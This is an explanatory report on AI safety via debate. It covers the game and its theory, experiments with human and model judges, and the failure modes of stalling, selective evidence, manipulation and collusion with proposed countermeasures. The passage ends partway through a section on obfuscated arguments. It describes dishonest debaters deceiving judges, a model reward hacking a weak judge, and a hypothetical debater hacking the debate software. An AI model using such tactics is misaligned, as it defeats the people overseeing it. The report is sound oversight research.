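# Stalling, manipulation, collusion and selective evidence in AI debate, and the proposed countermeasures

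## What an AI debate is and when it fails

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot settle themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, answer a question and argue over their answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and the winner gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems. Researchers have since tried it with human debaters and with language models, and have studied it as a mathematical game.

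Debate is meant to address a problem in how developers train AI. For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for success, so people reward the system for outputs they approve of. A standard example is a simulated robot's backflip, since a good one is hard to define but easy to recognize. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people rate or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they can't, a wrong answer with a well-hidden flaw gets the same reward as a right one, so training makes the model better at giving answers that sound right, even if they are wrong.

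Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is the same kind of training with an AI model in place of the rater.) They trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller, weaker model as the judge and only source of reward, and used the true answers only to check progress. After an early peak, the share of correct answers fell while the reward kept rising, because the model was learning which wrong solutions the judge would accept.

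### The game and its central claim

Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.

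A debate's protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when, how much they can say, and how the judge chooses the winner. The debate is used for training, so once training is over, a developer can stop after step 2 and use the answer.

The standard example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. The judge can't easily assess this, because there might be a better destination unmentioned. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and this puts him ahead for the moment. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. By then the judge has changed their mind several times and may have felt quite sure each time, so Irving and colleagues do not let the debate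 end merely because the judge feels ready to decide.

The proposal depends on its central claim, that lying successfully in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds and Alice lies, Bob can expose the lie, and he gains by doing so because the reward is zero-sum. Alice would then have done better by telling the truth. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the hope is that in every equilibrium of this game both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Two further hopes are that ordinary training can find such an equilibrium, or come near it, by having a model play against itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

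Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as an empirical matter, to be settled separately for each kind of question and judge. A refutation only works if the judge recognises it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people, who each read a debate between two language models about the culprit in a detective story. When one side's speeches used rhetoric built to exploit a bias, such as padding or needless jargon, verdicts moved toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The opponent's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent never pointed out the manipulation. The experiment shows that judges are easy to sway, but it doesn't show how well an alert opponent could undo the damage, which the central claim depends on.

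In the original proposal, each debater chooses its own answer, so neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Researchers call these the honest and dishonest debaters and measure how often the honest one wins. The labels refer only to the assigned answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a model assigned the correct answer may not believe it.

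### How one line of argument can stand for many

A full justification of "Alaska" would have to address every rival destination, every objection to each rival, every reply to each objection, and so on. These form a tree that grows exponentially with depth and is far too large for anyone to read, but a debate follows only a single path through it.

The path can still be informative, because Bob helps to choose it. If Alice's case has a weak point anywhere in the tree, Bob has reason to steer the debate there. If Bob steers as well as possible and Alice still wins, Bob would have lost on the other branches too. Irving and colleagues compare this to a novice watching two Go masters. The novice cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the result of a game between strong players is some evidence about which opening was best.

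A debate can stay this short only if a debater who drops one line of argument for another loses. If Alice had answered Bali with "Hawaii" instead of the passport problem, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a better answer than Alaska.

Counting prime numbers gives a precise example of the mechanism. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to about a million, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then gives a count for each half of the disputed range, Bob again picks the half with the error, and after twenty such steps they are disagreeing about one number. The judge tests whether that number is prime, having only had to add and subtract up to that point. Bob can always expose a false total this way if he knows where the error is.

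Irving and colleagues generalise this in a theorem. A judge limited to quick computations (technically, those that take polynomial time) can directly check solutions to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. The same judge, when judging a debate with optimal play, can decide every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. They present the result as an analogy. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty branch, and that the judge is an error-free algorithm instead of a human.

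### Consultancy, the usual comparison

A judge who reaches the right verdict after a debate might have reached it without one, so experimenters need a baseline. The usual one is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge can question the consultant but hears no opponent. A coin flip decides whether the consultant must defend the right answer or the wrong one. In the 2023 study, the consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so that the judge had the same amount of text in both conditions.

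Consultancy was designed as a worst case of RLHF, since in both a person faces a single expert that may be unreliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, people judged questions about short stories they had not read, using arguments and quotations from human experts who had. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference disappeared, perhaps because the model was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

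Consultancy should get worse as the consultant gets more persuasive, and there is evidence that it does. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result, in experiments reviewed in *Confirmation bias* (2025). In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read the arguments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Weaker AI models did not consistently improve as judges after debate.

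Some researchers criticise this baseline because a consultant who must defend a falsehood half the time may make consultancy look worse than a realistic single adviser, which would exaggerate debate's advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore used open consultancy, in which the model argues for an answer it has produced itself. Compared with this fairer baseline, adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked what the critic said. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a variant called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate has seen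 the other's. Any advantage that debate keeps over double consultancy must come from the debaters' ability to rebut each other.

### Feature debate, a model simple enough to solve

Experiments measure how often judges go wrong, but finding out whether a debate would go wrong even with perfect debaters requires a model in which perfect play can be worked out. Kovařík and Carey (2019) built such a model, called feature debate, in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* They based it on the 2018 paper's image game, in which debaters reveal single pixels of a picture that the judge cannot see.

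In feature debate a world is an endless list of features, w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function f of those features, also between 0 and 1, which covers yes-or-no questions as well as questions of degree. Both debaters know the whole world. The judge knows only how likely the various worlds are, which is the judge's prior. A debate runs as follows:

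- The debaters simultaneously give answers a₁ and a₂, each a number between 0 and 1.
- Chance decides who argues first. The debaters then alternate, and each argument reveals the value of one feature not yet revealed. Each side makes N arguments, and after these 2N arguments the judge's patience is at an end.
- The judge's belief, b, is the posterior mean of f: the average value of f over all worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by the prior.
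- The first debater receives |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|, and the second receives the negative of that amount. The debater whose answer lies closer to the judge's belief wins.

In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters make only true arguments. They justify this by assuming that the judge can test one feature per debate and punish a false report, so a debater would never gain by lying against an opponent who points out the lie. The judge calculates perfectly from the revealed features, except that it ignores that the debaters chose them to persuade it.

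The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the true one, |f(w) − a|. It ranges from 0, when the winning answer is true, to 1. Kovařík and Carey show that a debater's best answer is the belief the judge will hold after both sides have argued as well as they can. If that belief depends on who speaks first, any answer between the two possible final beliefs is equally good. Debaters therefore try to match the judge's final belief, and their answers are true only when that belief is true.

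Whether the true answer wins depends first on the debate's length. Kovařík and Carey prove that N rounds are enough whenever the answer depends on at most N features. Suppose the question is whether three independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, are all 1. Suppose also that they are, so the true answer is 1. Alice answers 1, Bob answers 0, and each can make three arguments. The judge starts with a belief of 1/8 that the answer is 1. As Alice reveals the three features in turn, that belief rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. Bob can only reveal features that have no bearing on the question. Alice ends with a payoff of 1 and Bob with −1. The general proof is no more complicated, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone and the other cannot prevent it.

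If the debate is one round shorter, Alice can reveal only two of the three features, Bob declines to reveal the third, and the judge's belief stops at 1/2. If Bob had answered 1/2 instead of 0, he would have beaten the true answer outright, and the debate error would be 1/2.

The second result about debate length is that stopping one round short can make the error as large as possible. When the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error after N rounds can be 1 in the worst world. This doesn't happen with coin-flip features, but it does if each feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and the question is still whether all three are exactly 1. The judge's prior then assigns zero probability to any feature being exactly 1, so the judge's belief stays at 0 even after Alice reveals two features that are. If the third is also 1, the true answer is 1 but the winning answer is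 0, and one more argument would have reversed the verdict.

That worst case requires a world to which the judge's prior assigns probability zero. The companion result is that the error can also be large on average. Suppose again that the features are coin flips, and the question is whether an odd number of them are 1. Odd and even remain equally likely until the last relevant feature is revealed, so if the debate is one round too short, the judge stays at 1/2 and the error is 1/2 in every world.

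Both constructions rely on questions in which a single missing fact can overturn the answer. Short debates do much better when later facts matter less and less. Kovařík and Carey also analyse a version in which each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature and each feature has at most half the influence of the one before. If the answer can vary by at most 1, nine rounds bring the error down to 1/8 or less, however many features there are.

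The model is also pessimistic, as its makers acknowledge, because its debaters cannot make general claims and be held to them. In an ordinary debate, Alice would assert that all three features are 1, Bob would have to name an exception, and the judge would check that one feature. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the queries a judge must make to the transcript when one debater performs a computation and the other challenges a single step. For a yes-or-no question that depends on all n bits of its input, the judge needs at least on the order of log n queries, and for questions as simple as the all-ones example, that order is also enough. The N + 1 result therefore applies only to debates that consist entirely of raw evidence.

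### Four ways to fail

In a single sentence in their discussion of future work, Kovařík and Carey list "stalling, manipulation, collusion, or selective provision of evidence" as things that may go wrong. They suggest two countermeasures in the same paragraph: exams that measure what the judge has understood, and a meta-debate on whether a debater is arguing fairly. They don't formally define the four failures there, but other parts of the paper supply most of what is needed to define them. The table defines each failure as the rest of this report uses it.

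| Failure | What happens | What it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | A debater makes moves whose purpose is to use up the debate before the opponent can complete a case | The judge's limited time |
| Selective evidence | A debater chooses or withholds true statements so that the judge draws a false conclusion | What the judge is shown |
| Manipulation | A debater wins through a weakness in the judge or the system instead of giving reasons that bear on the question | The judge's or the system's weaknesses |
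| Collusion | The debaters spare each other's faults because both gain from it | The debaters' incentives |

Feature debate can represent stalling and selective evidence. Kovařík and Carey construct a question with distracting evidence, in which one side raises a problem and the other must spend a turn explaining it away. Selective evidence is built into the rules, since debaters only choose which true feature to reveal. The model excludes manipulation and collusion because its judge has no bugs to exploit and its zero-sum payoffs mean the debaters cannot both gain. A proof that some feature debate reaches the truth therefore doesn't show that a debate would withstand either of them.

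The categories overlap. In the two-round debate above, Bob's conduct could count as selective evidence, because he withholds the third feature, or as stalling, because he fills his turns with irrelevant features until time runs out. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater that hacks the software running the debate so that both sides win forever, which begins as manipulation and ends as collusion. Kenton and colleagues observed a milder mixture in preliminary runs without a word limit. The critic wrote longer and longer attacks, as a staller would, but it won on almost every problem because the judge was biased toward long text.

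A remedy for one failure can also contribute to another. Kenton and colleagues stopped the runaway critic by limiting its critiques to 150 words, but they note that critiques this short may not explain a real error clearly enough for the judge to see it.

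## Stalling until the judge's time runs out

Stalling means using up the debate's time on purpose, so a long argument isn't necessarily a stall. For instance, Alice needs three turns to show that three features are all 1, while Bob can defend the false answer just by not helping her. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side has more to show than the other, but Alice isn't stalling, however many features there are. One way to identify a stalling move is to consider its value in a debate with no time limit. Alice's three facts would still count there, but a stalling move would be worth nothing because the opponent would eventually answer it and the judge's belief would return to where it was.

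### A problem, its fix and a lost turn

Kovařík and Carey's example of distracting evidence shows how a stall can work even when every statement is true. They start with any question whose true answer is 1 and add two features to it, x and y. If x is exactly 1 and y is not, the answer becomes 0. In every other case it stays as it was. So x = 1 is a problem for Alice's answer, and y = 1 is the fix. Each feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem and the fix equally improbable. In the world under debate, both happen to be 1, so the true answer is still 1. The debate then goes like this:

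1. At first the judge gives the problem no weight, so the two extra features have no effect on its belief.
2. Bob reveals that x = 1. Only an extraordinary coincidence could now save Alice's answer, and the judge's belief drops to 0, whatever she has shown so far.
3. Alice reveals that y = 1. The judge's belief returns to its level before Bob spoke.

Each side has used a turn and nothing has changed, but Alice needed her turn and Bob had no better use for his. The effect can also occur when the probabilities are small but not zero. If the problem and the fix each had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the judge's confidence that the extra features did no harm would start at about 99%, fall to 1% when Bob revealed the problem, and rise to 100% when Alice revealed the fix.

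Kovařík and Carey also describe a harsher version, in which the fix consists of several features that must all be 1. Alice then needs several turns to answer one of Bob's. Suppose that each side has ten moves, that Alice's case takes four, and that each distraction takes her three more to answer. She can answer two distractions and still finish her case, since 4 + 6 = 10. A third raises her total to 13 and she loses, although Bob has used only three of his ten moves. She can't ignore a distraction either, because a single unresolved problem keeps the judge's belief at 0.

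A longer debate solves this only if Bob runs out of distractions. Thirteen moves per side would be enough against three distractions. But if he can always find another, each extra move per side gives Alice one more reply and Bob one more distraction, which takes three replies to answer.

People can stall just by asking a question. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates that OpenAI ran between people in the second half of 2019, mostly on short physics puzzles. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. In an early debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater replied by asking what "the density varying" meant, offered one possible reading, and added a new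 question for the honest side to answer. According to Barnes and colleagues, this debater understood and was pretending to be confused "to play for time".

They report the exchange as an example of a common pattern but don't count how often it decided a debate. They say judges found it hard to keep track of which questions a debater had answered, and even motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were not reliable.

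A rule against requests for clarification would also hurt honest debaters. In the same physics debates, they sometimes had to ask because phrases that looked simple often had several reasonable meanings. Barnes and colleagues instead tried formats that narrow the debate to one disputed claim at a time and let debaters question a copy of their opponent. People can't be copied, so in one version of the rules a debater who got an unexpected answer could take the debate back to an earlier round and replay it. A debater who expected to lose could do this repeatedly so that the debate never finished. Barnes and colleagues relied on the players' good faith to prevent this.

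### The advantage of speaking last

A distraction is most effective on the final turn, when the opponent can't reply. If Bob speaks last in the example above, Alice's only defence is to reveal the fix before anyone has raised the problem.

The last turn matters even more in what Kovařík and Carey call unstable debates, where the verdict stays open until the end. The odd-or-even question with coin-flip features is one example. In another version, the judge doesn't stay at 1/2 but is confident throughout and keeps changing sides. Suppose that five features matter, that the judge gives each only a 1% chance of being 1, and that all five are in fact 1. The true answer is that the number of ones is odd. As the debaters reveal the features, the judge's belief changes as follows:

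| Relevant features revealed | Judge's belief that the number of ones is odd |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 98% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 100% |

Each time, the judge assumes that no more ones are coming. After four features, it is 99% sure of the wrong answer. If a question like this has more relevant features than the debate has turns, the last speaker can choose the verdict by revealing another relevant feature or wasting the turn on an irrelevant feature.

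Kovařík and Carey use the advantage of speaking last to detect debates that are going wrong. Suppose both debaters argue perfectly. Let H be the judge's final belief when the debater arguing for the higher answer speaks last, and L when that debater speaks first. In feature debate, speaking last never hurts, so the gap δ = H − L is never negative. If Alice answers H and Bob answers L, the judge ends at H when Alice speaks last and at L when Bob does, so whoever speaks last gains δ and the other loses δ.

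The gap limits how accurate the debate can be. Every answer from L to H is equally good for the debaters, and at least one end of that interval must be δ/2 or more from the truth, so an error of at least δ/2 is possible even with perfect play. If L is 0.2 and H is 0.8, for instance, the error can reach 0.3 when the truth is 0.5 and 0.6 when the truth is 0.2. The maximum error is exactly δ/2 when the truth is at the midpoint, (L + H)/2, and larger otherwise. Kovařík and Carey's paper prints the midpoint formula with a minus sign instead of a plus.

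Developers can therefore test a debate without knowing the right answer by running it in both orders. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. An unchanged result is much weaker evidence that it is. In the worst case of a debate that is one round too short, the judge stays at 0 whoever speaks last, so the gap between the two orders is 0 although the error is 1.

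Results in the 2018 proposal fit this pattern, although Irving and colleagues did not collect them to test it. In their image game, two programs argued over a handwritten digit and revealed four or six pixels in total to the judge, an image classifier. In one version, the dishonest program won if the judge chose any wrong digit, while in the other it had to name its false digit in advance.

| Rules | Honest program wins when it moves first | Honest program wins when it moves second |
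|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, no digit named in advance | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 pixels, digit named in advance | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 pixels, no digit named in advance | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 pixels, digit named in advance | 87.4% | 90.4% |

The honest program won most often where the order mattered least. With four pixels, making the dishonest program commit to a digit cut the effect of order from 17 percentage points to 3. However, these results come from one small game with one judge.

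Irving and colleagues suggest several ways to even out the advantage. The debaters could speak simultaneously, or hold two debates with the order reversed. A judge who gives numerical scores could also award compensation points, like those the second player receives in Go. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns because earlier research had found that judges can favour the second speaker. These measures make the contest fairer, but the verdict can still be wrong. If a coin flip decides who speaks last in the swinging debate above, each side has an equal chance of choosing the verdict, but accuracy doesn't improve.

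### Why a losing debater prefers confusion

A debater who expects to lose has a reason to complicate the debate even when it can't use up the judge's time. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. The fight makes the final score worse on average but creates some chance of winning, and the size of a defeat doesn't matter in Go.

The same calculation applies to a debate. Suppose the judge scores each debater from −1 to 1, and whoever scores above 0 wins. If Bob argues plainly, he will certainly score −0.2. If he confuses matters, he has a 30% chance of scoring 0.4 and a 70% chance of scoring −0.8. Confusing matters lowers his average score to −0.44 but raises his chance of winning from zero to 30%, so he should do it if only winning counts.

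Irving and colleagues point out that this incentive can also be useful. A debater who is behind may look for a subtle argument with a small chance of being decisive, and sometimes that argument will be correct. A rule that discouraged every gamble would also discourage this search.

### Limits, polls and graded scores

The most common protection against stalling is a limit on length. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, in part to keep human judges' attention. People's accuracy still improved under this limit. But the debaters were models that had not been trained to win debates, so they had little opportunity to learn how to exploit it.

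A limit also gives debaters a reason to stall, even when each side has its own allowance of turns. Separate allowances stop Bob from using up Alice's turns directly, but feature debate already has them, and his distractions still work there because she has to use her own turns to deal with them.

Fewer rounds can also make verdicts worse. Kenton and colleagues compared debates that ended with the critic's attack to debates in which the solver could reply. With their usual judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from the reply. They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, the reply helped, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the usual judge and no reply. Another round may therefore help most when the judge is least able to handle a long debate.

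Another countermeasure is to ask the judge's opinion after different statements, which Irving and colleagues propose as a check on whether a debate is converging. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind near the end, debate isn't working. Such a poll would reveal the judge who swings between 1% and 98%, or a sudden drop after a last-minute distraction. It can't show whether the drop was deserved, since a decisive refutation on the last turn would cause the same drop. It would also miss the debate that is one round too short, where the judge is steadily and confidently wrong.

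In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right. But the judges reported their confidence only before and after the debate, so the results don't show whether they changed their minds during it.

Graded scores are meant to deter a debater who gambles on confusing the judge. If Bob's reward were his score in the example above, confusion would lower it by 0.24 on average, and he would argue plainly. Irving and colleagues suggest scores of this kind but note that they require more information from the judge, and that it is unclear how to ask people for them. Such scores are easier to get from an AI judge. Radhakrishnan, in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, rewarded each debater by how much higher the judge model rated its answer than the opponent's. Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge's vote eight times and rewarded each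 side with its share of the votes.

Graded payoffs don't protect against a debater who stalls until the judge's time runs out. Feature debate already uses them, and a distraction still succeeds there because it changes the belief on which the judge bases the score. Graded payoffs can even reward small distractions that would earn almost nothing if only winning a majority counted. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This occasionally won it some of the votes but rarely a majority.

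### Undecided debates and admissions of ignorance

If a judge must name a winner when time runs out, they have to guess, and the guess may favor the staller. The debate plan Radhakrishnan describes would let a debate go undecided if neither side presents a complete and convincing case. This rule is meant for arguments too tangled for anyone to refute, but it would also keep a staller from winning by default. The experiments in the same update don't test this rule, because the judge always had to pick one of two answers and each debater made only one statement.

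A debater who is losing, though, benefits from an undecided debate. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and an undecided debate 0. If Bob has a 10% chance of winning by arguing normally, he averages −0.8, so he would gain by stalling until the judge gives up. Barnes and colleagues list this as an open concern, and worry that cross-examination might create new ways to force a draw. Punishing both debaters for an undecided result would remove the incentive to stall, but the game would no longer be zero-sum, and the debaters would have a reason to cooperate against the judge. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debates allowing draws did no better than training without a critic, but they don't say whether stalling was the cause.

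Irving and colleagues propose a stricter rule for questions that are too hard to settle. The judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can show the ignorance is justified. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating who would win a board game, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Bob says the game would take too long to resolve. He then has to prove it by playing on, with Alice trying to win quickly and Bob trying to delay his loss. If Alice wins within 100 moves, his claim was false. Otherwise, he has shown that the result depends on lines of play too long for this debate.

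Under this rule, a debater who claims that a question would take too long to settle has to hold out against an opponent who is trying to settle it, so the opponent can test the claim. It isn't enough for Bob to point out that very long games exist. In Go, for example, researchers have constructed games of more than 10⁴⁷ moves, but professional games almost never last more than 400. The very long games matter only if a player can force the opponent into one.

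Stalling can still do harm under the rule. In the debate with ten moves a side, Bob has three distractions and Alice needs 13 moves to answer them all. If Bob claims that ten moves are too few, he can prove it. The judge then learns that the debate can't settle the question, which is better than accepting a false answer, but Alice gets no reward for her correct answer.

Debaters can admit ignorance too often or too rarely, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. If debaters can always argue successfully that nobody knows, debate is useless. Developers would notice if admissions of ignorance became too common, but they might not notice if a debater should have admitted ignorance and the opponent couldn't win by pointing that out.

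### How little the judge has to read

Stalling would lose much of its force if the judge could safely ignore most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* proves that this is possible under certain conditions. The question must be a yes-or-no function of a string of bits, and a circuit must be able to compute it. A circuit is a network of simple steps, called gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The debate has three stages:

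1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit, ending with the answer.
2. Bob either accepts the computation or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named, then the gate's value and its two inputs, and checks that single step.

For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits, because about 20 bits are enough to identify any one gate. The paper's headline figure is around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is. This is somewhat optimistic, because the same formula gives about 43 if the circuit has a million times as many gates as the input has bits. But the number grows very slowly, and the main theorem shows that some multiple of log n queries, where n is the input length, is enough for every problem that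 debate can decide efficiently.

Stalling doesn't help a debater in this model. The number of messages is fixed in advance, so neither side can prolong the debate. The judge reads only the bits that matter, so padding doesn't tire the judge. The proof shows that the debaters can skip any round whose messages the judge would never read, without changing which side can force a win. Most importantly, Bob can raise only one objection, and he loses the debate if the step he names is correct, whereas in feature debate he faces no penalty for distractions.

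The result doesn't carry over directly to debates like the one about melting ice. It measures only how much the judge reads, not the work of the debaters, who may have to write and check millions of steps. It also requires a question that both sides can turn into an agreed circuit, so that the judge can check one step without understanding the rest. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues developed, judges were supposed to concentrate on the last round but sometimes had to read earlier ones to understand its claims. A debater who makes those earlier rounds confusing can still waste the judge's time.

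The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether the result holds for debaters with limited power, and whether debates between real language models need so few queries. Limited power matters because Bob's protection depends on finding the bad gate. If he can't locate an error in Alice's computation, she can win without stalling.

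## Shifting meanings and arguments too large to check

More debate time would defeat a staller who runs out of distractions, but it doesn't help against a debater whose words change meaning whenever someone challenges them, or against an argument with a flaw that nobody can find. Researchers at OpenAI met both problems in the human debates that produced the exchange about melting ice. They found a promising remedy for shifting meanings, but by the end of 2020 they had none for flaws that nobody could find.

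### How the OpenAI debates changed

Barnes and colleagues paired debaters who understood a problem well with a judge who didn't. They took the problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles on topics from mechanics to relativity. The puzzles need little calculation but depend on concepts that most people find confusing. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

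The researchers set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage. They had first planned to test whether debate beat simpler baselines by a statistically reliable margin. But a dishonest debater who wins 30% of the time has found tactics that work, and training could make an AI debater better at them.

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The researchers planned to have crowdworkers judge the transcripts, but the workers tended to rush. More capable judges were also unreliable, because the honest debater often couldn't keep the discussion on the weak point of the dishonest debater's case. The dishonest debater ignored questions or changed the subject, and both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive points.

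The researchers responded by making the debate recursive, so that each round covers one disputed part of the previous round. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or stake the whole debate on rejecting it. One of the rejected objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

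Recursion made stalling possible, since a debater who sometimes chooses the subject can return to the same question forever. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the fix, which is to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing where to go next.

It also made ambiguity more damaging. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't imply a spill, because the air has stopped displacing water. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would imply a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. When either step was challenged, the debater could switch to the meaning that made it true.

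A recursive debate separates each claim from the context that would have shown what it meant, which makes it easier for a debater to switch meanings. The judge can't rule against everyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters can't define every term in 250 characters either. Asking for a definition works when a word has two possible meanings, but not when a concept takes more text to pin down than the judge can read, because some room for reinterpretation always remains.

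### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Cross-examination relies on developers being able to copy an AI system. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the developer saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of the rest of the debate, and quote its answer to the judge. Several copies can answer the same question without communicating. The judge spends no time on this unless a debater quotes an answer.

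An example by Barnes and colleagues shows how this catches a change of definition. Alice, who is dishonest here, says that there are five prime numbers up to 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. She supports her total by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Her argument fails whatever "between" means, but it fails in different places:

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in that range | What is wrong with Alice's argument |
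|---|---|---|
| 5 is included | 5 and 7 | She has counted 5 twice |
| 5 is excluded | 7 | The second count should be one |

Without cross-examination, Alice can wait for Bob's challenge. If he says she counted 5 twice, she replies that the second range starts after 5. If he says the second range contains only one prime, she replies that it includes 5.

With cross-examination, Bob first asks a copy of Alice, saved when she made the claim, whether the range includes 5. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument he will attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it says that 5 is excluded, Bob challenges the second count, and the judge just has to check that 7 is the only prime from 6 to 10. If copies disagree, Bob can show the judge the contradiction.

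A copy might also refuse to give a clear answer. Barnes and colleagues hoped Bob could quote the refusal if Alice later relied on the claim, but they thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what debate can settle. Without it, even perfect debaters can only settle questions in PSPACE, meaning those a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs. To dispute such a computation, the debaters describe the contents of the memory at different times, and the judge must be able to read these descriptions. If the memory is too large to describe in full, Alice's descriptions are ambiguous and she can reinterpret them.

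Cross-examination lets Bob ask a copy for one bit of the memory at one moment. Since the copies can't see how the dispute has developed, their answers commit Alice to a single version of the whole computation, which Bob can search for the error. This extends debate to NEXP, a class believed to be larger. The proof of a "yes" answer in NEXP may be exponentially long, too long for the judge to read in full, but the judge can check any single step.

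There is less practical evidence for cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues report that it looked promising in several examples, but they give no accuracy figures. They also worry that AI systems trained this way would behave unstably. Both debaters are copies of the same model, so a dishonest debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent while giving the same answers as its own saved copies. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but can't coordinate in secret. They suspect such a game has no equilibrium, which would undermine the argument that training leads to honest play.

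### One false step among a million

The NEXP result assumes that Bob can find the error once Alice has committed to a version. Barnes found a case where this failed when debating both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side had a good argument that, without friction, water squirts equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, that water squirts farther from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so the dishonest side had an advantage.

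Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and they give a recipe for making one in formal logic. Say that Alice wants to defend a false statement, F. She picks some statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is equally likely to be true or false. Then she makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, because F is false. Neither debater knows which, so Alice didn't need to know where her error was. She can defend each claim the same way, using another uncertain statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After twenty rounds there are 2²⁰ claims, about a million, and only one is still false.

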